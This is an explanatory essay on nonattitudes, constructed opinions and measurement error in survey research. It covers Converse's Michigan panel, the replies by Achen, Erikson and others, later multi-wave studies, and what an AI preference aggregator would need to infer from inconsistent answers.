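# Nonattitudes and constructed opinions in public opinion research

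## What a survey answer might be measuring

Public opinion researchers study what populations think about political and social questions, mainly by surveying a sample of people and counting how many take each side. Readers of the results usually assume that these people already held views on the subject and that their answers describe those views. Political scientists have long had reason to doubt this, because many people give a different answer when asked the same question again.

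Researchers disagree about why people often give inconsistent answers to the same survey question. Some conclude that many answers are nonattitudes, meaning answers from people who have no attitude on the matter. Others think that people hold relevant ideas but form an opinion from them only when asked. Still others attribute the inconsistency to the questions, or argue that human choice is partly random. Which explanation is right affects what anyone can learn from a survey, and what an AI system could learn by predicting the answers.

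In 1956, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center asked a national sample of Americans whether they agreed that the federal government "should leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle" (quoted in *Nonattitudes*, Smith's 1981 review of the early debate). It asked the same people again in 1958 and 1960. The item became famous after the political scientist Philip Converse used it in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) to argue that much of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs on such issues. Interviewers in 1956 first told people that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion. Those who had one then chose from a card with five answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", with "not sure, it depends" in the middle.

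Suppose a woman in the sample disagrees in 1956, which puts her on the side of government, and agrees in 1958, which puts her on the side of business.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A person's lasting evaluation, for or against, of some object or policy | She has distrusted private power companies for years |
| Opinion | The side a person takes on a particular question | She says that the government should run the local power plant |
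| Preference | The option a person ranks above the others on offer | Between a public and a private utility, she would pick the public one |
| Nonattitude | An answer from someone who has no attitude on the matter | She has never thought about who supplies power, and says "agree" to be polite |
| Constructed opinion | An answer that a person assembles at the moment of asking, from whatever ideas come to mind | She remembers last month's electricity bill and disagrees because of it |
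| Panel survey | A survey that interviews the same people more than once, each round being a wave | The Michigan interviews of 1956, 1958 and 1960 |
| Stability | How far people's real views last from one time to the next | She favours public power in 1956 and still does in 1958 |
| Reliability | The share of the variance in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than noise | If three-quarters of the spread in answers comes from real disagreement, reliability is 0.75 |
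| Measurement error | The gap between a person's attitude and the recorded answer that comes from the question, the answer options or the recording | She disagrees, and the interviewer ticks "agree" |

Researchers can't observe attitudes, so they infer them from survey answers. Smith found that the rival camps basically agreed on what an attitude is. All of them could accept the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1946 definition, the intensity of a person's feeling for or against something. "Preference" is a looser word. Some writers use it for any stated choice, while the political scientists Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, define it strictly as a fixed fact about which option is better for a person, even if that person is unsure which one is.

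### Five explanations of a changed answer

The bluntest explanation is that the woman had no attitude to report. Converse thought this item especially likely to produce such answers. It mentions government and private business but does not make clear which of them would profit from which arrangement, so a citizen without a general political philosophy has little basis for an answer. He wrote that the issue is probably one that such a citizen "has never thought about before and will never think about again" outside an interview. Smith lists the motives that Converse had in mind for people who answer even when the interviewer has offered them a way out: to hide ignorance, to give the interviewer what she seems to want, or to meet a felt obligation to say something.

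In Converse's black-and-white model, an extreme version of this idea, some people hold perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers at random. If the random answerers choose between two options with equal probability, half of them will give the same answer in two waves of a survey and a quarter will give the same answer in three, so consistent answers don't prove that a person has an attitude.

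The line between attitudes and nonattitudes is less clear than the model suggests. Smith collected Converse's descriptions of nonattitudes, which range from "no belief at all" to "very ad hoc feelings". The first phrase fits someone who has no idea what the question refers to, but the second could fit someone who understands the question and sincerely forms a view only when asked. Smith concluded that attitudes and nonattitudes lie on a continuum, and that the model hides this by dividing people into two sharp groups.

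People may also change their answers because the question is ambiguous. Smith considers a man with a fixed view who wants private companies to own the power plants, under a strong commission that protects customers, and private firms to build and run housing, apart from some public housing for the poor. This would have been a common, mildly liberal position in the mid-1950s. The survey statement covers both industries, and "to handle" might mean to own, to build, or to run without regulation. In 1956 he thinks about ownership and strongly agrees with the statement. In 1958 he notices that it leaves out the safeguards he cares about, and strongly disagrees. Because his view hasn't changed, he could as easily have reversed his answer a day after the first interview.

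The example answers an argument of Converse's. He had classed as inconsistent only the people who switched sides between interviews, and he doubted that a real, unchanged attitude could produce swings that wide. Smith largely agreed that the answer card would not cause them, since its five options were clear and few people with real attitudes would choose the wrong side by accident. But a vague statement can cause them, because it lets a person evaluate one thing in the first interview and a different thing in the second.

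In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that both accounts are wrong about most people. In their view, citizens seldom have attitudes as specific as survey questions demand. They have a mix of considerations, or reasons to lean towards one side of an issue or another, and they answer from the ones that are in mind at the time. Zaller and Feldman borrow an example from Jennifer Hochschild, a political scientist who interviewed 28 people at length about equality. One of them, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Sartori was ambivalent. It would be odd to say that he had no opinion, since he had several, and a better-worded question would not have uncovered his true attitude, because his own views conflicted.

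The woman in the Michigan sample could be in the same position. In 1956 she may have thought of a steep bill from a private utility and sided with government, then in 1958 thought of a badly run public housing project and sided with business. Both answers would be sincere and based on things she believes. Which consideration comes to mind depends partly on chance, recent events and the questions asked just before.

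Jenke and King add a possibility that survey researchers had mostly left out. A person may know exactly what she thinks, be asked a perfect question, and still choose with some randomness. They call this intrinsic stochasticity and compare it to scanning the same patient twice. Even a flawless scanner would produce two different images, because the patient's heart and lungs move between scans.

Suppose the woman believes there is a 70 per cent chance that public supply would be better for her. If she always picked the likelier option, she would answer "government" every time. If she instead follows a pattern that psychologists call probability matching, she answers "government" 70 per cent of the time and "business" the other 30. The chance that two of her answers differ is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, although her belief has not changed. In general, the chance is 2*p*(1 −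 *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of the two answers. It peaks at 50 per cent when *p* is one half, which is the rate for someone who answers by tossing a coin. The woman's answers also vary by chance, but the probability of each one reflects something she believes.

This account overlaps with Zaller and Feldman's. As Jenke and King note, a random draw of considerations is one way a person's choices could vary. But the two accounts predict different results from an experiment that holds the context constant. Holding it constant should make people's answers more stable if changes of context bring different ideas to mind, but should help very little if the randomness is in how people choose.

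Finally, she may have changed her mind because her rent went up or her brother took a job at the power company. Every study of the other four explanations has to rule this one out, which is hard. Jenke and King set three conditions. Nothing relevant can have happened between the two interviews, the person must not remember the earlier question or her answer, and those who drop out before the second interview must be just as steady as those who stay. The first two conditions are hard to meet together. People may well remember an interview from ten minutes ago, but a gap long enough for them to forget it, such as two years, also gives their lives time to change.

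Smith points out that a person's opinion can really change from pro to con and back to pro with mood or private events, at times that differ from person to person. These changes will look like noise in statistical models based on the assumption that change accumulates over time.

### Stability and reliability

Stability and reliability are easy to confuse because unstable views and unreliable questions both produce changed answers. Stability is whether the view lasts, and reliability is whether the question captures it. A clear question about the president's performance can be reliable even when people's views change from month to month. The power-and-housing statement could be unreliable for Smith's mildly liberal citizen, whose view never changes.

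*Variance* measures how widely a set of answers spreads around its average. *Wellbeing measures for workers*, a review of workplace questionnaires, defines reliability in the standard way, as the proportion of that variance that reflects true differences between people. If everyone in a sample answered by tossing a coin, their answers would vary a lot, but the reliability would be zero.

Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, argue that reliability means accuracy, which takes more than repetition. Someone who hides an unpopular view in both interviews gives consistent but inaccurate answers. They also trace the chances for error in a single face-to-face question, counting seven transfers between the interviewer reading the words and marking the form, all before a clerk types the data. Their definition of measurement error is broad enough to include answers that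 people make up to cover ignorance, so it treats nonattitudes as a kind of error. The narrower definition in the table separates the two so that researchers can use evidence to distinguish them.

Researchers often summarise two waves of a panel with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how well people's relative positions in one interview predict their relative positions in the next. At 1, the people who agreed most strongly the first time still agree most strongly the second time. At 0, the first answers don't help predict the second. A correlation differs from the percentage of people who repeat their answer. If everyone answers a yes-or-no question at random in both interviews, with a 90 per cent chance of saying "yes" each time, about 82 per cent will give the same answer twice, but the correlation will be zero. If everybody instead moves one step towards "agree" on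 a scale, every answer changes but the correlation is still 1.

A low correlation between two interviews can come from unstable views, an unreliable question, or both, and the correlation alone does not show which. If errors are random and the question is equally reliable both times, the correlation is roughly the stability of people's real views multiplied by the reliability of the question. A correlation of 0.4 could then come from views that never change and a question with a reliability of 0.4, or from views with a stability of 0.5 and a question with a reliability of 0.8. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* notes that researchers who treat such a correlation as a measure of reliability typically assume that views did not change and that memory did not affect the answers.

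Smith and Stephenson use an invented example to show how much recording errors can inflate the apparent change in opinion. Suppose a question has two possible answers, 10 per cent of people really change sides between two interviews, and each interview records 10 per cent of answers wrongly, all at random. A person's two recorded answers differ if exactly one of three things happens, or all three: an error in the first interview, a real change, and an error in the second. This is true of 24.4 per cent of people, nearly two and a half times the share who really changed sides. A third interview helps to separate error from real change, but only with further assumptions about how views change.

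Even a clean estimate of reliability would not show whether low reliability comes from the question or the respondents. The same statement might draw perfectly reliable answers from people who follow the issue and pure noise from everyone else. Converse made this point against critics who wanted the questions rewritten, arguing that reliability depends on the respondents as well as the question.

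### What an AI system would have to infer

An AI aggregator is a system that infers what many individuals want from data about them and combines the results into a collective preference. If its data include the woman's two answers on housing and power, what it should infer about her depends on which explanation is true.

If she had no attitude on this issue, the system has nothing to infer and should record no attitude for her. It might still predict her answers fairly well, for instance by learning that she tends to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, but those predictions would not reveal a view on power or housing. The case is much easier if she had a stable attitude and the question was bad, because several better questions should bring the system closer to that attitude.

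Constructed opinions are harder to handle because only her stock of considerations lasts, and she forms a verdict only once something brings some of them to mind. The system's designers would have to decide which considerations to weigh and how heavily, and their choice could determine whether it records Vincent Sartori as for or against guaranteed incomes. If her answers are intrinsically stochastic, the system has to infer a probability. A system that has correctly learned that she answers "government" 70 per cent of the time, and so predicts that answer, will still get three answers in ten wrong, and more data about her will not improve on that. If she changed her mind, the system needs the date of each answer and a way to detect when its estimate of her opinion is out of date.

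Researchers who test AI-simulated respondents have already taken a side on this question, often without stating it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) observes that survey theory treats an answer as a probabilistic draw, and that evaluations of "silicon samples", in which language models answer in place of people, implicitly apply the same assumption to the models. Under this standard, a simulated person should be about as predictable from a description as a matching human. That is sensible if the randomness comes from human choice. If much of it comes from vague questions, a simulation that meets the standard reproduces the effects of that vagueness along with people's opinions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which put the same scenario to the same people repeatedly, raises a related problem for software that learns people's moral judgements from their choices.

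Many surveys interview each person only once. An aggregator with only the woman's 1956 answer would have a single "disagree," which all five explanations fit equally well.

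## Converse's panel study and the measurement-error reply

The Michigan panel of 1956, 1958 and 1960 covered eight policy issues. Five were domestic: guaranteed jobs, federal money for schools, fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing, school desegregation, and the statement about electric power and housing. The three foreign policy issues were economic aid to poorer countries, stationing soldiers abroad to resist communism, and whether the United States should stay out of the world's problems.

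Converse found that on a typical item, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. He estimated the figure for members of Congress at about 18 in 20, but he inferred this from their voting records, not from repeated interviews.

Answers about desegregation and fair treatment were the most stable, followed closely by those about guaranteed jobs. Stability fell as the subject became more remote from people's lives, so foreign aid and soldiers abroad ranked near the bottom. Smith puts the two-year correlations at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The power-and-housing statement ranked last, with a correlation of only 0.24 between 1956 and 1958.

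Party identification, the party people thought of themselves as belonging to, was far steadier than any of these policy views. Converse found this ironic because, in theory, a party is a means of carrying out policies, and people should hold on to ends more firmly than to means.

Converse's most important finding was that, in the Michigan data, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had really been changing their minds, and each change depended only on where a person currently stood, the correlation should have been weaker over four years than over two. A two-year correlation of 0.4, for example, should fall to 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, over four years. Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, says the panel's most remarkable discovery was that the frequency of changed answers varied so little with the time between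 interviews. The national totals had also barely moved, so if the changes were real conversions, those in one direction must have almost exactly cancelled those in the other.

Converse concluded that no single process of change, shared by everyone, could produce this pattern. He thought only two mixtures of processes could. In one, some people deliberately switch sides at every interview, remembering their previous answer two years later so that they can pick the opposite. He dismissed this as nonsense. That left the black-and-white model, which fits because random answers are no less alike after four years than after two.

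### The test on power and housing

Converse first tried the model on the power-and-housing item, where he expected many meaningless answers and little real change. People who understood this old ideological dispute would not easily change sides, and little happened between 1956 and 1960 to make them. School desegregation, by contrast, had been in the news since the Little Rock crisis.

If the model is right, everyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. The people who stayed on one side should include both those with real opinions and random answerers who happened to repeat themselves. Converse used the model's proportions of each to calculate an expected correlation of 0.47 for this group. He found correlations of 0.004 among the changers and 0.49 among the others.

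The model fitted the remaining issues less well. To illustrate, Converse gave a pair of correlations of 0.07 and 0.35, where the model predicted 0.00 and 0.47. He attributed the misfit to a small "third force" of people who had really converted from one opinion to its opposite. He admitted that he could not prove this, because many other models also fit data that depart from his. His case on seven of the eight issues therefore rests on their resemblance to power and housing, the one issue that fitted. On that issue, he put the group with settled opinions at under 20 per cent of the electorate, the smallest of the issue publics he mapped.

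### Pierce and Rose's objection

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had real attitudes on policy. They argued that a person's attitude is stable but their answers vary around it, because passing influences affect each answer and people can't match a feeling exactly to a point on a response card. They therefore treated a panel as two samples, one of the population and one of each person's possible answers over time. On this model, they concluded, Converse had severely underestimated the number of people with attitudes. They also showed that the answers did not have the even distribution that coin-tossing would produce.

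According to Smith, Converse answered that people can choose at random without giving each option the same chance, as a biased coin does. In his published reply, *Comment* (1974), Converse also objected that Pierce and Rose had tested his model on the wrong items. The model requires that nobody's real attitude changed, and he had never claimed that for the other issues. He added that readers could easily mistake a figure of 99 per cent in one of their tables for the share of variance that answers in two interviews had in common, which was about 10 per cent on the power item.

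Pierce and Rose also faced a problem of definition. If every variation in a person's answers counts as scatter around a real attitude, no amount of variation can show that the person lacks one. In Erikson's version of the black-and-white model, people without attitudes on power and housing have a 0.586 probability of giving the "pro" answer. He notes that this probability could itself count as their true position, which would make "nonattitude" a misnomer, since everyone has some probability of agreeing. But a slight lean towards "agree" might come from politeness rather than from any evaluation of private power companies.

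### Achen's model

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, thought that the methods of Pierce and Rose left their main results open to several readings, and he called Converse's reply to them powerful. But he too blamed the questions, and he used a more standard model to make the case. Write *x* for a person's recorded answer in a wave, *p* for the person's true opinion at that time, and *u* for the error:

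*x*₁ = *p*₁ + *u*₁, *x*₂ = *p*₂ + *u*₂, *x*₃ = *p*₃ + *u*₃

In its simplest form, the model assumes that errors are unrelated to people's opinions and to each other, and that they have the same variance in all three waves. It allows opinions to change, but assumes that a person's change between the first two waves is unrelated to their change between the last two.

These assumptions let us estimate the error from reversals. If an error makes a woman's 1958 answer too favourable to business, her opinion will seem to move towards business between 1956 and 1958, then back towards government by 1960. Real changes would not produce such reversals on average, because the model assumes that successive changes are unrelated. In symbols, the covariance of *x*₂ − *x*₁ with *x*₃ − *x*₂ is minus the variance of *u*₂.

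If the answers have a variance of 1 in every wave, the error variance is therefore 1 + *r*₁₃ − *r*₁₂ − *r*₂₃, where *r*₁₃ is the correlation between the first and third waves, and so on. With correlations of 0.40 over each two-year interval and 0.38 over four years, the error variance is 1 + 0.38 − 0.40 − 0.40, or 0.58, which leaves a reliability of 0.42. Dividing the observed correlations by the reliability gives corrected correlations of 0.95 over two years and 0.90 over four, so the estimated opinions change little even though the raw answers look erratic.

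Achen's corrections for measurement error raised the stability estimates in the Michigan data, and he concluded that vague questions caused nearly all the inconsistency. Smith reports that stability estimates from models of this kind usually exceed 0.90. Erikson's average four-year estimate was slightly lower, at 0.84. He pointed out that this allows a good deal of change in the long run, because compounding it over 32 years leaves a correlation of only 0.25.

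Achen and Erikson both checked their assumptions. People at the end of a five-point scale can err only towards the middle, so errors can't be completely unrelated to opinions. Achen merged the five answers into three, which should have made this problem worse, and got virtually the same results. Erikson considered whether answers might have been noisier in 1958, the middle wave, because there was no presidential election that year. Extra noise in that wave would make opinions look steadier than they were. But age, race, religion, education, occupation and region together predicted people's answers slightly better in 1958 than in the other two years, which is evidence against extra noise.

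Smith counted six correlations above 1.0, which is impossible, among Erikson's 36, and took such results as a sign that the data violate the assumptions. In the example, if the four-year correlation had been 0.42 instead of 0.38, the reliability would have been 0.38 and the corrected two-year correlation 1.05. When the true correlation is close to 1, sampling error alone will push some estimates above 1, so a few such estimates do not discredit the method, though they do show that a corrected correlation of 0.95 is less precise than it looks.

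Two other limits matter more. First, the calculations leave out everyone who declined to take a side in any of the three interviews, and therefore many of the people most likely to lack an attitude. By Smith's account, this removed 30 to 50 per cent of Achen's sample, depending on the issue. Second, *u* includes passing moods and random choices by people with no opinion, so the correlations do not show that the noise comes from the wording.

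### Two models that fit the same three interviews

A small example shows how completely the two accounts can agree. Suppose opinion on a two-option item is evenly split, and 35 per cent of people change sides between any two interviews, as on Converse's typical item. If "agree" counts as +1 and "disagree" as −1, the average score is 0 and the variance is 1. The correlation between two waves is therefore the share of people who repeat their answer minus the share who change it, which is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

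The black-and-white model assumes that a share *f* of people have fixed views and the rest answer at random in each wave, as if tossing a coin. Half of the random answerers change sides between two waves, so the share of all people who change is (1 − *f*)/2 and the correlation between waves is *f*. If *f* is 0.30, the share who change is the required 35 per cent.

In the error model, everyone has a fixed view but misreports it with probability *e* in each interview. A person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The correlation is then 1 − 4*e*(1 − *e*), or (1 − 2*e*)². Setting this to 0.30 gives:

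*e* = (1 − √0.30)/2 = 0.226

The share who change sides is again 2 × 0.226 × 0.774, or 35 per cent.

A third interview does not separate the models. Under the black-and-white model, the people who give one answer three times are all those with fixed views and a quarter of the coin-tossers:

0.30 + 0.70 × 2 × (½)³ = 0.475

Under the error model they are the people who report correctly three times or wrongly three times:

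(1 − *e*)³ + *e*³ = 1 − 3*e*(1 − *e*) = 1 − 3 × 0.175 = 0.475

The match follows from arithmetic. Anyone who changes their answer gives one answer twice and the other once, so exactly two of their three pairs of answers differ. If 35 per cent of people differ on each pair, then 3 × 0.35 / 2, or 52.5 per cent, must change at some point, whatever the reason.

With a fourth interview the models come apart. Under the black-and-white model, the share giving one answer four times is 0.30 + 0.70 × 2 × (½)⁴, or 0.3875. Under the error model it is:

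(1 − *e*)⁴ + *e*⁴ = [1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)]² − 2[*e*(1 − *e*)]² = 0.65² − 2 × 0.175² = 0.36125

| | 30% fixed, 70% toss coins | Everyone fixed, 22.6% misreport each time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two waves | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Change sides between two waves | 35% | 35% |
| Same answer three times | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Same answer four times | 38.75% | 36.1% |

The gap in the last row is only 2.6 percentage points. The standard error of such a share in a sample of 1,000 people is about 1.5 points, so even four interviews might not settle the matter, although later researchers tried with four-wave panels.

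Converse's test on power and housing can't distinguish the models for the same reason. Under the error model, everyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 gave one right answer and one wrong answer, and either order was equally likely. Their 1958 answers are therefore unrelated to their views and can't predict their 1960 answers. Under either model, 73 per cent (0.475/0.65) of the people who repeated their answer will give it a third time, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers is 0.46. Converse's own figures were slightly different because the real item was not evenly split and he used four answer categories. On a two-option item with a moderately uneven split, the models still match as long as the two sides can have different error rates.

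Converse's list of processes that could explain the data was therefore too short. In a note he considered people with a 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent chance of taking one side, but left them out because the data could be explained without them. That is true, but the data are also consistent with such people. In the error model everyone is like this, with a 77.4 per cent chance of reporting their own side. An AI system that learned to predict the 1960 answers from the other two waves would do equally well under both models, although only 30 per cent of people have a view for it to infer in Converse's model and everyone does in the error model.

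Erikson also reasoned that if people answer an item at random, their answers should be unrelated to their opinions on other issues. He measured the relationship with gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, and found an average of 0.60 among people who had kept to one side and 0.29 among those who had changed. Because 0.29 is not zero, he rejected a literal reading of the black-and-white model. Smith replied that the difference between the groups was just as striking, since gamma was about half as large among the changers. Smith also noted that Converse had ruled out real change only on the power and housing item. When Smith compared that item with the four other domestic ones, the average gamma in 1956 was 0.447 for the steady group and 0.085 for the changers. In 1958 the averages were 0.411 and 0.126.

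These figures seem to support Converse, but they are also consistent with Achen's measurement-error model. If people have fixed views and make random errors, any one answer from a person who changed sides is as likely to be wrong as right, so it should be unrelated to the person's other opinions. Both models therefore predict a gamma of zero among the changers. A gamma above zero suggests that some people really changed their minds, or that something affected several answers in the same interview.

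### Does the noise belong to the question or the person?

The two models differ in how error is spread over people. In the black-and-white model, some people answer without error and the rest answer at random, while in the error model everyone makes about the same amount of error. Erikson identified this as the point in dispute, and resolving it requires information about people beyond their answers to the item.

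Converse's claim that reliability depends partly on the respondents is true by definition, since even a clear question will have low reliability among people who nearly all agree. To defend the idea of nonattitudes, he needed the stronger claim that people who care about an issue make fewer errors on the same question than people who do not.

Converse used the open-ended parts of the interviews to identify people who had raised a particular controversy without prompting. Their answers to the matching policy question were much steadier and began to approach the stability of party identification. This is direct evidence for his claim, but the groups were very small, and he did not report the correlations or how many people each group contained.

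Achen and Erikson tested the claim on the whole panel and found little support for it. Achen estimated each person's error from their three answers and tried to predict it from their characteristics, but the relationships were very weak. Such estimates are rough, which would weaken any relationship, but he argued that allowing generously for this would not change the result. Erikson found that error on the eight items was, if anything, slightly greater among people with high political sophistication than among those with low sophistication. Smith also found essentially no link between consistency and education or general political involvement. Converse himself later described the differences by education as "quite trifling", although he still found that party activists answered more steadily than other people.

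These results are strong evidence against the idea that a politically aware minority has attitudes on everything and the rest of the public on nothing. They are weaker evidence against Converse's claim that different people have attitudes on different issues. A farmer may follow farm prices closely, ignore foreign aid, and have an average score for political interest. Smith cites telephone panels by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which people who thought an issue important answered more consistently on it, while education had an irregular effect. Erikson objected that this defence requires interest in one issue to be unrelated to interest in others, which seems unlikely. But he also reported Converse's surprising finding that people who were steady on one issue were hardly more likely to be steady on another. He left open a milder version of the theory, in which people give their steadiest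 answers on the issues that interest them most.

Another approach is to keep the question the same and change only its subject. Smith describes a panel from 1972, 1974 and 1976 that asked people to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. Ratings of Edward Kennedy correlated at 0.722 over two years and 0.671 over four. For Henry Jackson, a less famous senator, the figures were 0.445 and 0.343. Only the name differed, so unclear wording can't explain the gap. Smith thought it implausible that many more people had really changed their minds about Jackson, and accepted Converse's explanation that more of them had no attitude towards him. But some of the gap could arise because Kennedy divided people more sharply, since a wider spread of real feelings raises a correlation even if the errors are the same size.

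Converse had argued that members of Congress gave coherent answers to questions just as simple as the public's, so the questions could not explain the public's less coherent answers. Achen pointed out that Converse had reworded the questions for Congress because the public versions were too crude. Later studies met this objection by asking both groups identical questions. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney 2019) reports that politicians and other elites still gave much steadier answers than the public.

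Freeder and colleagues suspected that general political knowledge was the wrong measure. They used an American panel that interviewed people in 1972 and 1976 about four economic issues, including taxes on the rich and government health insurance, and averaged each person's answers to reduce measurement error. The correlation over the four years was 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth of the sample and only 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth. They then sorted people by whether they knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on each issue. The correlation was 0.88 among those who got this right on all four issues in both years, and 0.36 among those who did so on none.

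Freeder and colleagues do not claim to know whether learning the candidates' positions steadies people's opinions or whether having firm opinions leads people to learn those positions. But everyone in the panel answered the same questions, so vague wording could produce a gap that large only if it confused people who did not know the positions far more than people who did. This is close to what Converse meant when he said that reliability is not a property of the question alone.

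## Later panel studies with more questions and more interviews

Asking people the same question in three interviews doesn't provide enough data to distinguish between theories of why their answers change. Later researchers tried to address this by interviewing people more times or by combining their answers to several questions.

Feldman (1989), in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, argued that the dispute had lasted so long because three-wave panels contain too little information to show whether a model fits. In the usual measurement-error model, three interviews provide six facts: the variance of the answers in each wave and the covariance between each pair of waves. The model has six unknowns, so it will fit almost any data, and a good fit is no evidence for it. Five interviews provide 15 facts for 10 unknowns, so the model can be tested. Feldman used a five-wave panel and found some evidence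 for both nonattitudes and measurement error, but concluded that neither model could adequately explain the answers and offered a third interpretation. By then he was working with Zaller on the theory of considerations they published in 1992.

### Hill and Kriesi's three groups

Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, extended Converse's black-and-white model. They used a Swiss panel that asked people four times, between December 1993 and autumn 1995, about six policies to reduce pollution from cars. On each policy, their model sorts people into three groups:

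- Opinion holders stay on one side throughout, though they may move between mild and strong agreement.
- Vacillating changers draw a fresh answer in every interview, with probabilities that do not change over time.
- Durable changers switch once, either from one side to the other or from "no opinion" to a side, and then stay there.

Anyone who switches sides more than once must be a vacillating changer, but most other patterns are ambiguous, so the model estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group. On speed limits, fixed supporters made up about 25 per cent of the sample. Vacillating changers made up 39 per cent and agreed 52 per cent of the time, so just under 3 per cent of the sample (0.39 × 0.52⁴) would be vacillating changers who agreed all four times by chance. Someone who agreed in all four interviews therefore had roughly a one in ten chance of being a vacillating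 changer, if we ignore how strongly they agreed.

| Policy | Opinion holders | Vacillating changers | Durable changers | Opinion holders who were opposed | Vacillating changers' answers that were "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 53% | 39% | 8% | 53% | 45% |
| Carbon dioxide tax | 40% | 53% | 7% | 48% | 37% |
| Large rise in petrol price | 44% | 48% | 8% | 63% | 45% |
| Promoting electric vehicles | 39% | 57% | 4% | 10% | 24% |
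| Car-free zones | 58% | 40% | 2% | 7% | 31% |
| Parking restrictions | 37% | 58% | 5% | 19% | 33% |

Converse had put the random group at about 80 per cent on power and housing. Hill and Kriesi's unstable group was smaller, and they doubted that its members answered at random. If they did, they would be equally likely to agree or disagree. A version of the model with this assumption could not reproduce the data on five of the six policies. The exception was the petrol price, on which vacillating changers happened to be almost evenly split. In a companion article, *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (2001), Hill and Kriesi concluded that ambivalence described these people better than nonattitudes did.

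An uneven split is weak evidence for ambivalence, because Converse had already allowed that random answers could favour one side. Vacillating changers agreed more often than they disagreed on all six policies. Politeness may explain part of this, but politeness alone should tilt the answers by a similar amount each time, and the tilt varied a lot. Vacillating changers were most favourable to the three policies that opinion holders overwhelmingly supported, which suggests that they were responding to the policies' content.

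Hill and Kriesi also used the model to argue against the measurement-error account. The answers of a typical vacillating changer varied two to three times as much as those of a typical opinion holder, and they thought it implausible that the same question would produce such different errors in different people. This argument is partly circular, because the model defines opinion holders as people who never cross sides. In the earlier worked example, people who all held fixed views but reported them with error gave almost the same pattern of answers as a mixture of opinion holders and coin-tossers, even after four interviews. Fitting a model with separate groups to their answers would probably produce two groups, although there is only one.

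A better test would sort people by something other than how much their answers change. *Beyond Black and White*, a 2025 conference paper by Agerberg and Christensen, did this by letting people say how ambiguous their opinions were. In a year-long, three-wave panel, the more ambiguous opinions were less stable, and in a separate experiment they were also easier to change by persuasion. An unclear question could make people feel unsure, but it would not obviously make them easier to persuade. The ambiguous opinions also often had enough structure to help predict how they would change, which would not be the case if people were answering at random.

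### Do people return to where they started?

In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey asked whether changes of opinion last. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed several groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014. If people update their views and keep the new ones, the second answer should predict the third best, and the first should add little. If people have settled dispositions and their answers only vary temporarily around these, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

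Kiley and Vaisey found that most adults' answers fitted settled dispositions better than lasting change, while people under 30 seemed more likely to still be forming their dispositions. This matches the pattern in Converse's Michigan panel and has the same limitation, because people who answered by tossing a coin in every interview would also show no lasting change. Kiley acknowledges in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* (2021) that the method cannot distinguish stable attitudes from no attitudes at all.

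He therefore applied Hill and Kriesi's model to 544 questions from 10 panels. Durable changers made up less than 5 per cent of the sample on about half the questions, and more than 10 per cent on only 17 per cent of them. The larger shifts were mostly in opinions about prominent public matters, such as Richard Nixon between 1972 and 1976, a period that included the Watergate scandal. Vacillating changers outnumbered opinion holders on most questions. On same-sex marriage, a major political issue at the time, 51 per cent of people were opinion holders, 44 per cent were vacillating changers and 5 per cent were durable changers.

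Kiley's study relies on the same model, so it has the same circularity problem. But it covers enough questions to show that their design affects how stable the answers are. People gave steadier answers to questions with fewer options, and to questions about specific policies or behaviour rather than broad concepts. Format and subject together explained about half of the variation between questions in the rate of vacillation. Some of this variation must be due to the questions themselves, though a broad question may draw unstable answers either because it is vague or because few people have thought about its subject.

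### What averaging does

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the measurement-error account in 2008 by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject. One of their scales combined 25 economic questions that an American panel answered in both 1992 and 1996. The averages were much more stable than the answers to single questions, and the three researchers concluded that most people had stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy.

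Suppose each answer is the sum of a person's general leaning on economic policy, which never changes, and noise that is unrelated from one question to the next. If the leaning accounts for a share *r* of the variance in a single answer, the noise accounts for 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* answers leaves the leaning as it is but divides the variance of the noise by *k*. The correlation between two interviews is then:

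*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*] = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. If *r* is 0.30, the correlation is 0.30 for one question, 0.63 for four and 0.91 for 25.

Freeder and colleagues object that averaging several questions reduces noise from any source, so the resulting rise in stability cannot show that flawed questions caused the instability. They model an answer as a true attitude plus three kinds of noise, all of which averaging can reduce: measurement error, variation in which considerations happen to be in mind, and noise that affects only people who do not know which positions belong to which party.

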